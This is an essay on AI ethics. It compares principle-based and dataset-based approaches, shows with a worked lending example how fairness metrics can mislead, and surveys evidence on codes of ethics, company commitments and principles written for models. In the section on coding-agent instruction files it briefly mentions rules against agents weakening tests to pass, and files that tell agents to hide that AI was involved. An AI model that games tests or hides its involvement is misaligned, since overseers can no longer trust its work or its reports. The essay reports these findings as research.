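# Principles, Training Data and Fairness Metrics in AI Ethics: What They Can Address and How Anyone Can Tell

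## What the two approaches are and what is asked of them

AI ethics is the study of how people ought to build and use artificial intelligence, and the practical work of getting them to do so. Much of that work follows one of two approaches. People who take the principle-based approach start from general written commitments, such as fairness, transparency or accountability, and try to derive practice from them. Those who take the dataset-based approach locate the problem in data and the statistical patterns they leave, so they document the data, rebalance or reweight them, and measure how a model's outputs differ between groups. Critics doubt that either approach addresses the causes of the harm AI systems do. The field also has no agreed way to show that an ethics intervention left anyone better off than they would have been without it.

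### How a record becomes a decision

Both approaches developed around predictive systems, such as those used in lending. A bank keeps records of its past borrowers in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each measurement, such as income, debts or years in the same job. One column, called the label, holds the outcome the bank wants to predict, such as whether the borrower repaid within two years. During training, software adjusts a formula until its output matches the past borrowers' labels as closely as possible. The finished formula is the model. Given a new applicant's row, it returns a score such as 0.82, which the bank reads as an 82% chance of repayment. In *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) call the move from old rows to a new person a "leap of faith", since the bank has to assume that this applicant will follow the pattern of past borrowers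 with similar records.

Labels are less reliable than they look, because the recorded outcome is often a stand-in, or proxy, for what people care about. The Coleridge Initiative's textbook chapter *Bias and Fairness* gives the example of studies of reoffending, where the researcher wants to know who commits a new crime but the records show who was arrested again. If police patrol some groups more heavily than others, the arrest records partly measure policing, so a model could predict rearrests perfectly and still be wrong about who commits new crimes.

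A score also has no effect until an institution attaches a consequence to it. Deployment means that a particular institution uses a system on particular people, with its own staff, rules and consequences. A US judge who sees a defendant's risk score before trial can respond to the same score by releasing the defendant, with or without supervision, setting bail or ordering detention. The judge can also ignore it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that introducing a predictive model amounts to a change of policy, and that accuracy on past data is a poor guide to what the change will do.

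### Guidelines and metrics

Organisations began to issue AI ethics guidelines in large numbers after 2016. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), a survey of these guidelines, found 84 documents, 88% of them issued after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The survey sorted their contents into eleven principles, five of which appeared in more than half of the documents: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence (avoiding harm; 60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Solidarity appeared in six, and no principle appeared in all 84.

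This result does not establish a global consensus, though people often cite it as evidence of one. Some of the convergence comes from the coding, which put everything from the absence of bias to a right of redress under the heading "justice and fairness". Jobin and colleagues found disagreement within the shared headings about what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they apply to and how to carry them out. Organisations that agreed on transparency, for instance, wanted developers to disclose different things, including source code, the use of data, the limits of a system and the money invested in it.

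*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), a larger survey, collected 200 documents from 37 countries and found 17 principles in them. Of these documents, 129 dated from 2017 to 2019, including 61 from 2018. The sample covered five languages and came largely from two public inventories, so the peak may partly reflect what those inventories had gathered. The survey classed 98% of the documents as soft law, meaning guidance that creates no legal obligation. Even among the documents that governments issued, fewer than one in five proposed binding rules.

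Corrêa and colleagues suggest that scandals helped to set off the boom, including the 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They also note that most guidelines rest on some form of principlism, a method from medical ethics of reasoning from a short list of mid-level principles that people with different moral theories can share. It is disputed whether this method works for AI. Mittelstadt argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that AI development lacks medicine's duties to a patient and its proven ways of turning principles into practice.

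Fairness research began to grow rapidly at about the same time. In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) counted fewer than ten papers a year on reducing bias in models between 2009 and 2016, then 20 in 2017 and 46 in 2018. Of the 341 papers they surveyed, 123 altered the training data, 212 changed the training procedure and 56 adjusted the outputs of a finished model, with some papers doing more than one. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) defined the field more broadly and so drew on a different set of papers, counting 53 from 2021, 145 from 2023 and 156 from 2025. Nearly half of their 692 papers dealt with fairness in general, and they argue that specialists in health care or language models take their definitions from this work. US-based first authors wrote 58% of it, and Shrestha and colleagues worry that methods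 developed in so few settings will fail elsewhere.

Most of this research depends on fairness metrics, which are numbers that compare how a model treats different groups. A metric might be the gap between two groups' approval rates, or the gap between the shares of creditworthy applicants in each group whom the bank turns away. Metrics belong with the dataset-based approach because they describe a system through its statistics. An analyst can compute a gap in approval rates from a table without knowing what the loan is for or what happens to a borrower who falls behind.

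In practice the approaches overlap. Corrêa and colleagues point out in the 2022 preprint of their survey that tools for removing bias already presuppose a principle of fairness. Jobin and colleagues, in turn, found guidelines that proposed more accurate, complete and diverse training data as the answer to unfairness. They also noticed that this answer conflicts with another popular commitment, giving people more control over their own data, because a developer who needs ever larger datasets will find that hard to do.

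### The evaluation problem

Suppose an organisation adopts some ethics measure, of either kind. To say that it worked is to claim that a chain of four links held:

1. The organisation states a principle.
2. Its staff change what they do.
3. A measurable property of the system changes.
4. People's lives change.

The evaluation problem is that there is no agreed way to show that every link in the chain held. Success at one link does not show success at the next, as the example of a hypothetical bank can illustrate.

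Suppose a bank announces that it will lend fairly. The announcement changes nothing if the lending team never reads it. Suppose the team does read it, and starts documenting its training data and reporting approval rates every quarter for two groups of customers, A and B. Each group has 1,000 applicants. The team's practice has now changed, but every quarter the bank approves 600 applicants from A and only 300 from B. The team then lowers the score that applicants from B need, and the bank approves 600 from each group. The gap in approval rates, a standard fairness metric, falls from 30 percentage points to zero.

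Whether group B is better off depends on what happens to the 300 additional borrowers. In this example, a repaid loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and a default lowers it by 100. A borrower who repays with probability *p* can expect a change of 50*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above two thirds. Among the original 300 borrowers, 90% repay, and there are two possible repayment rates for the additional 300.

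| Lending to group B | Loans | Repaid | Defaulted | Total change in credit scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old threshold | 300 | 270 | 30 | +10,500 |
| New threshold, 75% of newcomers repay | 600 | 495 | 105 | +14,250 |
| New threshold, 40% of newcomers repay | 600 | 390 | 210 | −1,500 |

The metric is zero in both of the last two rows. In one, the group gains from the change, and in the other it ends up with lower scores than if the bank had lent it nothing.

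The arithmetic is a simplified version of a model in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018). The paper proves that when a lender equalises approval rates across groups, either for all applicants or only for those who would repay, the disadvantaged group's average score can rise, stay the same or fall. Under a mild assumption, a lender who maximises profit never lowers that average. Satisfying a fairness metric therefore doesn't guarantee that the disadvantaged group benefits. However, the model covers only one round of lending and assumes that a refusal doesn't harm an applicant's score. The range of cases in which the metric lowers the group's average score also shrinks if the bank has been underestimating how often the group repays.

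More recent work on the same lending problem shows that the error can run in the opposite direction. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, compared lending policies that give different weights to fairness, and judged each on the population it would produce after deployment. A policy that looked like the best compromise on the old data could do worse than a fairer one that caused the lender no greater loss, because loans had turned some applicants into better risks. They also warn that a gain for the lender may not be a gain for applicants. If the lender measures its losses by wrong predictions, its results can improve when applicants become less creditworthy, because correctly refusing a loan counts as no loss.

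The last link also needs a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. If credit scores in group B rise in the year after the bank lowers its threshold, higher wages may have lifted everyone's scores that year. We can compare the old and new thresholds in the table above only because its figures are invented; a real bank sees how each customer fares under only one of them. It could estimate the effect of the change by choosing at random which branches adopt the new threshold and following the customers of both sets of branches.

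It also has to decide what to compare the model with, such as the old model or the loan officers who would decide if there were no model. Liu, Raji and colleagues borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an institution would do without a predictive model, which is usually to apply manual rules about who has priority. A model with a visible gap between groups might still be an improvement on those rules, but measuring the model alone cannot show whether it is.

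Researchers have run such comparisons on prediction tools, with mixed results. Liu, Raji and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advising based on student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. An observational study of a Wisconsin system that predicts which pupils will drop out suggested a weak effect or none. In a pilot, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers access to a tool that recommended employment programmes for jobseekers, but the caseworkers largely ignored it. These studies tested prediction tools rather than ethics measures, but a bank or a welfare office could test one in the same way.

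### Three positions

Opinion on the two approaches divides roughly three ways.

One view is that the tools are adequate if people apply them well, so failures should be addressed with clearer commitments, better data and more careful measurement. Much technical work is naturally read this way. Hort and colleagues, for example, treat fairness as the absence of bias, which makes it something an engineer can in principle achieve, though they caution that results on public datasets may not carry over to real applications.

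Another view is that the tools are useful but incomplete. Barocas and colleagues hold that no statistical criterion can establish on its own that a system is fair, and that a system can satisfy one and still be blatantly unfair. They nevertheless defend studying individual decisions, partly because it lets people press a specific firm or agency for changes it could actually make.

The third is that the tools divert attention from the real problem, which lies in who sets a system's goal, which institution uses it, and the structural injustice around both. Some who hold this view suspect bad faith. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, describe the charge of "ethics-washing", that companies use ethics to protect their reputation without accepting any real constraint. The diversion can also happen without bad faith. Mussgnug (2025), in *Technology as uncharted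 territory*, argues that when ethicists treat AI as new moral ground, they make it easier for developers to overlook the norms a field already has. His examples include mental health chatbots whose makers share users' disclosures with marketers, which breaks the rules of therapist-patient confidentiality.

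## Stated principles and the argument that they are not enough

### How principlism works in medicine

Principlism grew out of scandals in medical research. In the Tuskegee study, US government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. Congress responded with the National Research Act in 1974, and a commission set out three principles for research on human subjects in the Belmont Report of 1978. The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress then developed a version for medicine as a whole. *PrinciplismQA* (2025), a test of how language models handle medical ethics, lists the four principles of their version: autonomy (a patient's right to make informed decisions, including refusing treatment), non-maleficence (avoiding unnecessary harm), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest) and justice (fair access to care and fair use of resources).

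Doctors and ethicists can decide very little from principles alone. They first have to specify each principle, which means narrowing it until it is clear what someone should do. "Respect autonomy" becomes "obtain informed consent before surgery", and then a requirement that the surgeon explain the main risks in words the patient understands and record the patient's answer.

Specified principles can still conflict, so people also have to balance them. If a patient who is bleeding heavily refuses a transfusion on religious grounds, beneficence favours giving it and autonomy counts against it. Doctors generally accept a competent adult's refusal, but they generally don't accept parents' refusal on behalf of a small child, because the child has made no choice of its own. In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, Ratti (2025) distinguishes principles from rules on the ground that a rule ends deliberation,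 while people weigh principles against each other.

Few doctors have to work out how to apply ethical principles from scratch. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* points out that the four principles of medical ethics rarely come up explicitly in clinical decisions, because hospital policies already contain the results of earlier arguments. Ethics committees handle hard cases, licensing boards can bar doctors from practicing, and patients can sue.

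### Mittelstadt's four premises

AI guidelines borrowed the principles but not these institutions. Mittelstadt argues that four differences between medicine and AI development make it doubtful that the principles will work as well in AI.

One difference between medicine and AI development is whose interests come first. Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, meaning that they must act in the patient's interest rather than their own. AI developers have no equivalent duty to the people their systems affect. A company that builds a credit model, for example, owes its duty to its shareholders and sells to a bank. The applicant may have the most to lose but is neither owner nor client, so ethical decisions become a contest between interests.

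Mittelstadt also said that the principled approach could be called a success if AI ethics led to a unified regulatory framework with clear fiduciary duties towards users and the people whose data a system processes. The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest. It bans some uses of AI and requires companies behind high-risk systems, including credit scoring, to manage risks, check their data and provide for human oversight. But these are duties to make and run a product properly, and none of them obliges a developer to put a credit applicant's interests first. The premise still holds, though it is weaker where an established profession uses the system, because a doctor who consults a diagnostic model still has all her usual duties to her patient.

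Ratti thinks the comparison between AI development and medicine matters less than it seems. He agrees that the two aren't much alike, but Beauchamp and Childress derive their principles from a "common morality" that applies to all human conduct, which includes building AI. This is a good reply to the claim that the principles don't apply to developers. But Mittelstadt worries that developers won't act on them, and firms have put profit first despite this shared morality.

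Medicine also has a long record of failing and then revising its standards. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, required doctors to maximise benefit and minimise harm but contained little about what patients wanted. Respect for autonomy came later, partly because the Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee study were exposed. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never learn how their choices affected people, and their associations' codes are short and theoretical. No statute or standard can supply such a history. Auditors can check an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, but the standard describes a well-run organisation and does not specify what a good developer would refuse to build.

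Mittelstadt argued that agreement on a principle does not carry over to the requirements people derive from it, so someone has to justify each step of the translation separately, and AI had no proven method for doing so. There are now many proposed methods. Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI ethics principles to practices*, offer a three-step method for high-risk fields such as defence, in which an independent board drawn from several interested groups turns principles into criteria for developing and deploying a system. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, describe a general shift from the "what" of AI ethics to the "how". But the new methods are still unproven, without the generations of testing and revision in practice that medicine's codes have had.

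Law has done most to weaken the premise about accountability. A negligent doctor can lose her licence and face a malpractice suit, whereas the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest bodies for computing professionals, can at most expel a member, who can carry on working. Weak enforcement matters because codes of ethics reduce misconduct only when organisations build them into their culture and enforce them, according to a meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites. A company that breaks one of the AI Act's bans now risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This is a real penalty in Europe, but it falls on the company rather than on individual developers, and it does not compensate the person harmed. Mittelstadt found it odd that states license doctors but not the people who build systems to replace a doctor's judgement.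 He suggested starting with developers of high-risk products, such as facial recognition for the police, but these developers still do not need a licence.

### Vague, conflicting or unenforced

People who say that principles don't work may mean that the principles are too vague to decide a case, that they conflict and nobody has ranked them, or that nobody enforces them. These complaints have different remedies.

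Suppose a bank promises that its lending model will be transparent and protect privacy. To make the model explainable, the bank builds one that compares each applicant with the most similar past borrowers. When it refuses a loan, it shows the applicant the age, occupation, postcode, income and repayment outcome of the five closest matches, without their names. An applicant in a small town reads that a 58-year-old vet in her postcode defaulted, and she recognizes the person.

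Whether the bank kept both promises or broke one depends on what transparency and privacy mean. Transparency might require releasing the records themselves, a list of the factors that counted, or only a general account of how the model works. Privacy might forbid releasing names, or releasing anything from which a neighbour could work out a name. Mittelstadt calls such ideas "essentially contested concepts" because reasonable people hold different versions of them for political and philosophical reasons. A bank can therefore pick whichever version suits the product it already has.

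Now suppose the bank makes its principles specific. It defines transparency as "every applicant may see the records that decided her case", and privacy as "no customer may learn another customer's repayment history". Both rules are clear, but the bank cannot obey both. It needs a way to decide which takes priority, and there is no accepted ranking to consult. Petersen (2021) discusses the same problem in *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*, for algorithms used in criminal sentencing, where accuracy, privacy, non-discrimination and transparency can all conflict.

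The bank might compromise by showing only averages over at least fifty similar borrowers. This would make the vet much safer, but the applicant could no longer check whether the bank had matched her with the right people. Reasonable banks could choose different compromises. A guideline could still require each bank to choose one, publish it and give its reasons, which would help applicants even without a universal ranking.

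Suppose, finally, that the bank writes its compromise down, but a developer with a deadline releases the version that shows the raw records. The bank's principles are no longer vague or in conflict, but nobody there has the authority to stop the release. Better philosophy would not give anyone that authority.

Models can also expose private data when nobody has asked for an explanation. Fu, Hosseini and colleagues (2021), in *P4AI*, point out that attackers can reconstruct private training data from some computer vision models, a serious matter if the data came from patients. They analyse the problem with the four medical principles and add a fifth, "enforcement". This would involve a short public statement of each model's ethical risks and a committee that comments on the ethics of papers already accepted for publication. Researchers would also refuse to use models that need too much computation,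 in order to cut carbon emissions. These measures all rely on the goodwill of other researchers, so there is still nobody to enforce the principles.

*(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) finds that software engineers still approach AI ethics mainly through principlism, and that they know the principles but have trouble applying them. Software agents that write code add a further difficulty, because specifying and balancing principles both require someone to notice that there is a decision to make. An agent that adds a feature to a program may also determine how long the program keeps personal data and whether it copies the data into a log. If a developer then approves the whole change at once, perhaps no person has considered either choice.

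### Are the principles useless?

*The uselessness of AI ethics* (Munn, 2022) makes all of these complaints and draws a stronger conclusion from them. Munn calls the principles "meaningless" because terms such as sustainability are so broad that even the oil and gas industry promotes its AI as sustainable. He calls them "isolated" because developers learn little ethics at university and then join an industry with a record of sexism and racism, which a code about products does not address. He also calls them "toothless". In 2019, for example, Google announced an outside council to review its projects against its AI principles, but the council would have had no power to stop a project.

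So far this is Mittelstadt's case in harsher language, but Munn adds that the principles do harm. He argues that in a "zero-sum world", the money and expertise that go into writing them are lost to better work. By this he means both broader work on oppression and the concentration of power, and narrower work: checking a model's accuracy for different groups, documenting datasets, auditing systems and holding companies to account.

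Munn's claim that ethics guidelines are useless is easier to support than his claim that they do harm. He doesn't estimate what the guidelines cost or show that the people who wrote them would otherwise have been auditing datasets. His narrower alternatives also overlap with the principles he criticises. Transparency was the most common principle in the survey by Jobin and colleagues, and one of the audit frameworks he recommends asks developers to check their work against their organisation's principles, which is hard to do if the organisation has none.

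Ratti argues that some of Munn's criticism is misplaced because Munn expects principles to do what only rules can do. He compares principles to a constitution, which gives general direction while a community works out the laws and standards for particular cases. This comparison answers the complaint about vagueness fairly well, but it is weaker against the complaint about enforcement. A constitution usually comes with a legislature and courts (one reason some critics would rather start from human rights law), and Mittelstadt's argument is that AI developers have nothing equivalent.

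Principles can give more concrete guidance when they are specified for a particular use. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) accept that bare principles are too abstract and set out to narrow seven of them for companion chatbots. The seven are the four principles of medical ethics plus respect, the promotion of human relationships and extra protection for groups at higher risk. They then work out what these principles require in five kinds of situation. If a user says that her neighbours are plotting against her, the chatbot should acknowledge her fear without elaborating the story, separate feeling from fact and encourage her to check. If a user is becoming attached to the chatbot, it should not use endearments, claim a unique bond or penalise the user for leaving.

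A reviewer could check a transcript for endearments, but not for "beneficence". Other requirements, such as a "calm and bounded tone", remain matters of judgement. Xu and colleagues also rank the principles for one type of case. When a user's life is in immediate danger, physical safety comes before every other aim. For a user with a chronic illness, they leave the balance between protection and autonomy to the context. This kind of work can remedy vagueness and partly resolve conflicts between principles, but people have to repeat it for each use of AI, since the requirements for a companion chatbot would be of little help to the bank.

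Principles may also have an effect before anyone makes them specific, by giving people a shared vocabulary. Mittelstadt credits principlism in medicine with giving doctors a common language for recognising bad practice. A developer who has learned to ask about privacy might object to the bank's five records even if no rule covers them, and employees or journalists can hold a company to the principles it has published. How often this happens is uncertain. Munn cites an experiment in which telling developers to consider the ACM's code of ethics made no discernible difference to their decisions.

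### The pull towards technical problems

A shared vocabulary can also narrow a debate if it makes some problems much easier to discuss than others. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 major guidelines and found that the most common items were those for which engineers had, or could develop, a technical fix. For example, large technology companies already offered software for measuring and reducing bias. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of the 21 guidelines. By contrast, two covered protection for whistleblowers, and only one covered the hidden resources and labor behind AI, such as energy and the poorly paid workers who label data. None covered industry funding for university research.

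Hagendorff concludes that guidelines tend to treat a system as an isolated object for experts to optimise, and neglect the relationships around it. His counts largely fit this conclusion, but the common good and well-being, for which no company sells a toolkit, appeared in 15 guidelines, as many as safety did. The influence could also run the other way, with engineers building privacy tools because people already cared about privacy. The omissions are better evidence. Protecting whistleblowers and disclosing who pays for research are familiar ideas, but they would constrain the organisations that write guidelines, and software updates could not achieve them.

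### Ethics washing

Ethics washing is a more serious accusation, especially when critics say its purpose is to avoid binding regulation. In Hagendorff's account, a company publishes principles and joins an association such as the Partnership on AI, which gives legislators the impression that the industry can govern itself. Munn adds that companies lose little by this because they can define the principles to fit decisions they have already made.

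Showing that a company has done this is harder than describing it. The most detailed recent attempt is a January 2026 study of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, by Wilfley and colleagues. They collected 424 articles from the company's website, dated December 2015 to July 2025, and tracked 75 concepts in them by counting words. They also reviewed 180 research publications that OpenAI wrote or co-wrote and selected 30 that mentioned ethics for closer reading.

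Some form of the word "ethics" appeared in 16 of the web articles (3.8%) and 31 of the publications (17.2%). The web article that used it most announced the appointment of a compliance officer, whose previous job title had contained the word. OpenAI had labelled 52 of its research posts "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them mentioned ethics in the text. Meanwhile other terms became far more common on the website:

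| Mentions in web articles | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Safe, safety | 121 | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 12 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 5 | 4 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |

These are raw counts, so some of the growth may mean that OpenAI was publishing more. More publishing would not explain why it mentioned safety about a hundred times as often as ethics in 2024. Wilfley and colleagues think the choice of words has effects inside and outside the company. In their view, talk of safety favours technical and compliance staff and marginalises questions of justice and the communities affected. They describe their results as evidence of significant ethics washing.

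The counts show that OpenAI's public language is overwhelmingly about safety and risk, but they are weak evidence of ethics washing. OpenAI hardly mentions ethics, so it is an odd example of a company that hides behind ethics. If it was deflecting regulation, it must have done so mainly by talking about safety, and showing this would require comparing its statements with what it built and what it lobbied for. Wilfley and colleagues themselves call for research that compares companies' statements with their technical practice.

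The other reason is that word counts measure concerns only roughly. As Ratti notes, safety can be another name for non-maleficence, so a post about preventing harm may address ethics without using the word. Counts can also overstate a concern. Use of "policy" surged on OpenAI's website in 2017, with 143 mentions, but mostly in the technical sense from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a system's way of choosing actions. Wilfley and colleagues found this by looking at the surrounding phrases.

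Ethical principles have sometimes fed into regulation rather than keeping it away. In medicine, US rules on research with human subjects drew on the principles in the Belmont Report. In Europe, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published AI guidelines in 2019 based on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. One member of the group called the guidelines "lukewarm" and "deliberately vague" in an article that described them as ethics washing. Five years later, the AI Act, which carries fines, cited them in its preamble.

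That sequence counts against the idea that voluntary principles generally replace regulation. It does not show that the principles caused the law, or that Europe would have taken as long to regulate without them. To find out whether a particular company used ethics principles to delay regulation, researchers would need its lobbying records, its internal documents, and a case where it had to choose between a published principle and a profitable product.

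## Whether principles change what developers, companies and models do

Outsiders rarely see a company choose between a published principle and a profitable product. Researchers have therefore tested things that are easier to observe, such as whether developers decide differently after reading a code of ethics and whether companies can show that they kept their commitments. More recently, they have tested AI models, because companies now write principles for them too.

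### Developers

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) ran the experiment that Munn cites on the ACM's code of ethics, and reported it in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the US, and asked each to imagine having just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and gave them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the others only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

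Everyone then read 11 vignettes about dilemmas at work and chose between two actions or answered "unsure". In one vignette, the developer could either download company data to a personal drive to work at home or stay late at the office. McNamara and colleagues favoured vignettes on which a small pilot group had disagreed, because a code of ethics can hardly change a choice that everyone already makes.

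They found no statistically significant difference on any vignette, among either students or professionals. The result was the same when they excluded the two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least thirty seconds on the company description.

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the code had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. With one test for each of the 11 vignettes, and assuming the tests are independent, there would be a 43% chance of at least one significant result even if the code had no effect.

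McNamara and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/11 (about 0.0045), the next with 0.05 × 2/11, and so on up to 0.05. The largest p-value that falls below its threshold counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones.

The correction determined whether the result for a vignette about intellectual property was significant. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 35 (71%) chose the first of the two actions, compared with 28 of the 56 (50%) who had not. If "unsure" counts as the middle answer, the test that McNamara and colleagues used gives a p-value of about 0.02. That would be significant in a study with a single vignette, but it is well above the corrected threshold of 0.0045. The gap could be due to chance, or it could be a real effect that the study was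 too small to confirm.

The study was too small to reliably detect modest effects. With about 50 professionals in each group, and a choice on which people otherwise split evenly, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the code changes the answers of about 27 in every 100 people. For the students, the figure is about 35, and the correction raises both figures. The study would probably have missed the effect of a code that changed the answers of one in ten developers, though a company with thousands of developers might consider that effect worthwhile.

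The comparison was also narrow. Both groups heard that their new employer cared about ethics, so the experiment tested only what a code adds to that message. Some of the professionals in the comparison group may already have known the code. The group given the code read it once and reported what they would do in an imaginary job, with no colleagues to remind them of it or managers to enforce it.

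Later writers have overstated the result. Hagendorff summarised it as showing that the effectiveness of ethical codes is "almost zero". *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) uses it to support the claim that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. McNamara and colleagues concluded only that they had found no evidence of an influence, and warned that a larger sample might produce significant results.

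Experiments in other fields have had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people facing simulated decisions chose unethical options less often when there was a code of ethics, and two that found no significant effect. They modelled their own experiment on one of those two, a study of business students. They also cite research on information systems employees in which codes did little to prevent computer misuse, while a tendency to deny responsibility mattered more. These findings are consistent with the meta-analysis Mittelstadt cites on the importance of enforcement.

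A side result suggests that news stories may influence decisions more than codes of ethics do. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal were willing to build such software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned it, and 42 were willing. But knowledge of the scandal was not randomly assigned, and students who follow such news may already have been more cautious.

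Asking developers to work through ethical problems may also do more than asking them to read about ethics. Vakkuri and Kemell (2019), in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, studied five teams of Finnish students, each developing a prototype in a ten-week course. Their teachers required them to use RESOLVEDD, a nine-step method from business ethics for analysing a problem and justifying a decision. In interviews afterwards, Vakkuri and Kemell found that the method had prompted the teams to consider ethical issues and take more responsibility, even though they used it only because they had to. The study had no comparison group, and students whose assignment includes presenting ethical issues will find some. It is still a useful counterweight to the ACM experiment, because the students practised for weeks, while the ACM participants only read for a few minutes.

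### Companies

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety testing, security and public trust. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the text of these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company has a programme to detect threats from insiders. They scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

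The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Scores were especially low for protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's permission. The average on this commitment was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies imply 17%.)

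A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment, which does not show that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures secret. A company with excellent defences that published nothing about them would score the same on weight security as a company with no defences.

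High scores can mislead too. The average score for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, but half the companies made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions undercut them. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

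Even complete information about what the companies did would not show whether the commitments caused it. For instance, every company published information about what its models can do, but companies like to advertise that anyway. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. To estimate the effect of signing, researchers could score the same companies on their practices before July 2023, or compare them with similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did about each commitment, and in particular whether they did anything they would not have done otherwise.

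### Principles written for models

A company can also give principles directly to a model. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents that describe how their models should behave, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls the Model Spec.

OpenAI and Anthropic use these documents to train their models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), the people who rate answers for OpenAI's training data follow the Model Spec, and OpenAI has trained some of its models to reason about the document before they reply. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution to generate training examples and rank responses. Earlier versions of the constitution were lists of standalone rules. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026), the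 current one puts more weight on the reasons behind each principle, in the hope that the model will apply the principles sensibly in new situations.

A model can learn the text of its principles in training. Before Anthropic published its constitution, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that was not part of its operating instructions. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that Anthropic then confirmed it had used the document in training. But a model that can recite a principle may still fail to act on it, just as a developer can know the ACM code and ignore it.

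Developers also write principles for models. Coding agents are models that write and edit software with some independence, and their users often keep instruction files for them alongside the code. For *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) collected 40,079 such files from 8,893 public software projects. They used two language models to find passages that matched any of the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles, and checked samples by hand. They found at least one such passage in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects.

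| Principle | Share of files | A typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% | Get a person's approval before deleting anything |
| Transparency | 16.0% | Summarise changes and report failures |
| Privacy and security | 15.1% | Keep passwords out of logs |
| Reliability and safety | 14.4% | Do not weaken a test to make it pass |
| Fairness | 5.6% | Make the text translatable |
| Contestability | 1.2% | Let users override the agent's decisions |
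| Human-centred values | 1.2% | Preserve the user's own style |
| Wellbeing | 0.6% | Do not flood volunteers with work |

These instructions are much more specific than most published guidelines, so they avoid the complaint that principles are too vague to act on. They are also much narrower. Gao and colleagues read 93 of the fairness files closely and found instructions about translation, accessibility and plain language, but nothing about discrimination or bias. Most instructions concerned developers and other people working on the project, and few mentioned the wider public. Some worked against the principle they fell under. Of 15 files about crediting AI for its contributions, six included instructions for the agent to remove any sign that AI had been involved.

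The 39.4% probably overstates ethical concern, since a developer who forbids an agent to weaken tests might simply want working software. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this. They did not test whether agents obey the files. Developers can enforce some rules in software, for example by blocking the agent from reading a password file, but almost all the ethics-related passages were plain text that an agent could fail to follow.

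### How well models follow the documents

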